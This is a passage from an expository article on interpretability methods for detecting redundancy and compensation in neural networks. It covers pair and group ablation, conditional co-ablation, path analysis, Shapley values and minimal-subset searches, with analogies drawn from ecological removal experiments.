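The obvious remedy is to remove pairs, but there are often too many to test. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 pairs. Testing every pair on a thousand texts would take about 134 billion runs, compared with 16 million for single features, and there are about 733 billion triples. An ecologist studying fifteen species has only 105 pairs, but testing each pair in four plots would take 420 plots, and the Portal site has 24.

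Testing only active features reduces the number of pairs to 4,950 if 100 features are active on a token. The inactive features can be left out because removing one feature does not cause the others in the same dictionary to be recalculated. But most of the compensation described above happened in later layers, where an ablation can activate previously inactive units, so those would need testing too.

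Researchers can also remove whole groups. If one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 causes an effect, they can find it in 14 steps by ablating half the features, seeing which half is responsible, and repeating with that half. This works badly when two features are redundant, because once they fall into different halves, ablating either half leaves the effect intact. A group can also look unimportant when some members raise the output and others lower it, because their effects can cancel.

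Group removal can at least reveal redundancy. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) ablated components that gradients had ranked highly in transformers trained to sort. Removing one changed accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing all of them together cut it by 43.8%. The paper describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average loss for one component, not by the sum of the losses. With five components, for example, the single losses would add up to 15.5%, and the joint loss would be about 2.8 times that. The paper also reports a mean loss of 25.4% for the same class of components, with a spread of 23.2, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

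If one part of a mechanism is known, another method takes less computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablates every other unit twice, once in the intact model and once with the known part removed, and ranks units by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2, this takes two runs per text for each of the 141 other heads, plus two shared reference runs. The ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablations and 0.5 for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the known part, lowered the score to about 0.40, so the method was not just responding to a damaged model.

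On other behaviours, the ranking correlated only weakly with how much each head actually repaired (0.12 on average). The method also requires researchers to choose what to remove first. If A and B compensate for each other perfectly, ablating either one alone has no effect, so researchers would need another clue, such as a large direct effect, to make that choice.

### Path analysis

Ecologists can sometimes avoid multiple removals by using path analysis, in which they diagram which species affect which and estimate the strength of each effect. Wootton applied it to ecological communities in 1994. Power and colleagues thought it promising because researchers need to manipulate only one or two strongly interacting species and can then monitor many others.

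Suppose each extra starfish per square metre lowers mussel cover by 20 percentage points, and each point of mussel cover lowers seaweed cover by 0.5 points. The indirect effect of a starfish on seaweed is then −20 × −0.5 = +10 points. If each starfish also directly lowers seaweed cover by 2 points by dislodging it, the total effect is +8 points. A regression estimates each direct effect while controlling for the other species that affect the same one.

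The result depends on a correct diagram. A missing arrow gives a wrong total, and a diagram with a backwards arrow can still fit the data. The usual version of the method also assumes that effects are linear and additive, which fails when either of two species is enough on its own. If every island surveyed has both bats and birds, seeds are always carried, and the data cannot be used to estimate what would happen if both were missing. At Portal, a diagram based on the 1990 community could not have included the pocket mouse, which arrived later.

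### Shapley values

Shapley values are a way to divide an outcome among units that may interact. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among the players who earned it. In a network, a unit's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when that unit is added back to an ablated model, taken over every possible order of adding the units back.

Take three units. The right answer gains a lead of 6 points only if C is present along with at least one of A and B:

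| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Removing A or B alone from the full model doesn't lower performance, and removing C lowers it by 6 points. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to the full 6 points and are above zero for A and B. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes work that ranks neurons by estimated Shapley values for this reason.

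The average doesn't show whether other units can compensate for a loss, though. A unit that always adds 1 point by itself also has a Shapley value of 1, but removing it takes away a point, while removing only A takes away nothing. Redundancy also divides the credit. If any one of 100 features could supply the 6 points, each would get 0.06, and a ranking would put all of them near the bottom although the model depends on the group. That ranking would mislead a researcher who needs to know what happens when the whole group fails.

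Going through one order for 16,384 features also takes 16,384 runs on each text, so researchers can only sample a few of the possible orders. Most of those runs would use a model with thousands of features missing, a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Searching for sets that are enough

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of units that can produce a result. One way to do this is to remove units one at a time, leaving each out for good if the result still occurs. With A, B and C above, testing A first leaves B and C, while testing B first leaves A and C. Both answers are correct, but each search finds only one of them.

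Checking every subset avoids this if there are few candidates. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The test questions took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on the first-step question, whose answer is France, and checked whether the answer changed from "Paris" to "France".

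Across three small models, the full group of neurons switched the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that could cause the switch had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause it.

These subsets are close to the opposite of backups, because if one could cover for another, changing the other would not switch the answer. The effects of single neurons mostly added up, so changing any subset that took enough off the right answer's lead was enough to switch it. If the lead were 3 points and four neurons were worth 2, 1, 2 and 1, changing either the first two or the last two would cancel the lead. Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the original lead was under 4 points and in 4 of 13 where it was larger, but chose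 that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Yavuz detected interactions above the noise in only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons. This suggests that redundancy was rare within these groups, but Yavuz's method of selecting neurons made it hard to find. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons in each group by their individual effects, half by measurement and half by estimates from gradients. A neuron that matters only when another fails would score near zero on both, so Yavuz would probably not have chosen it.
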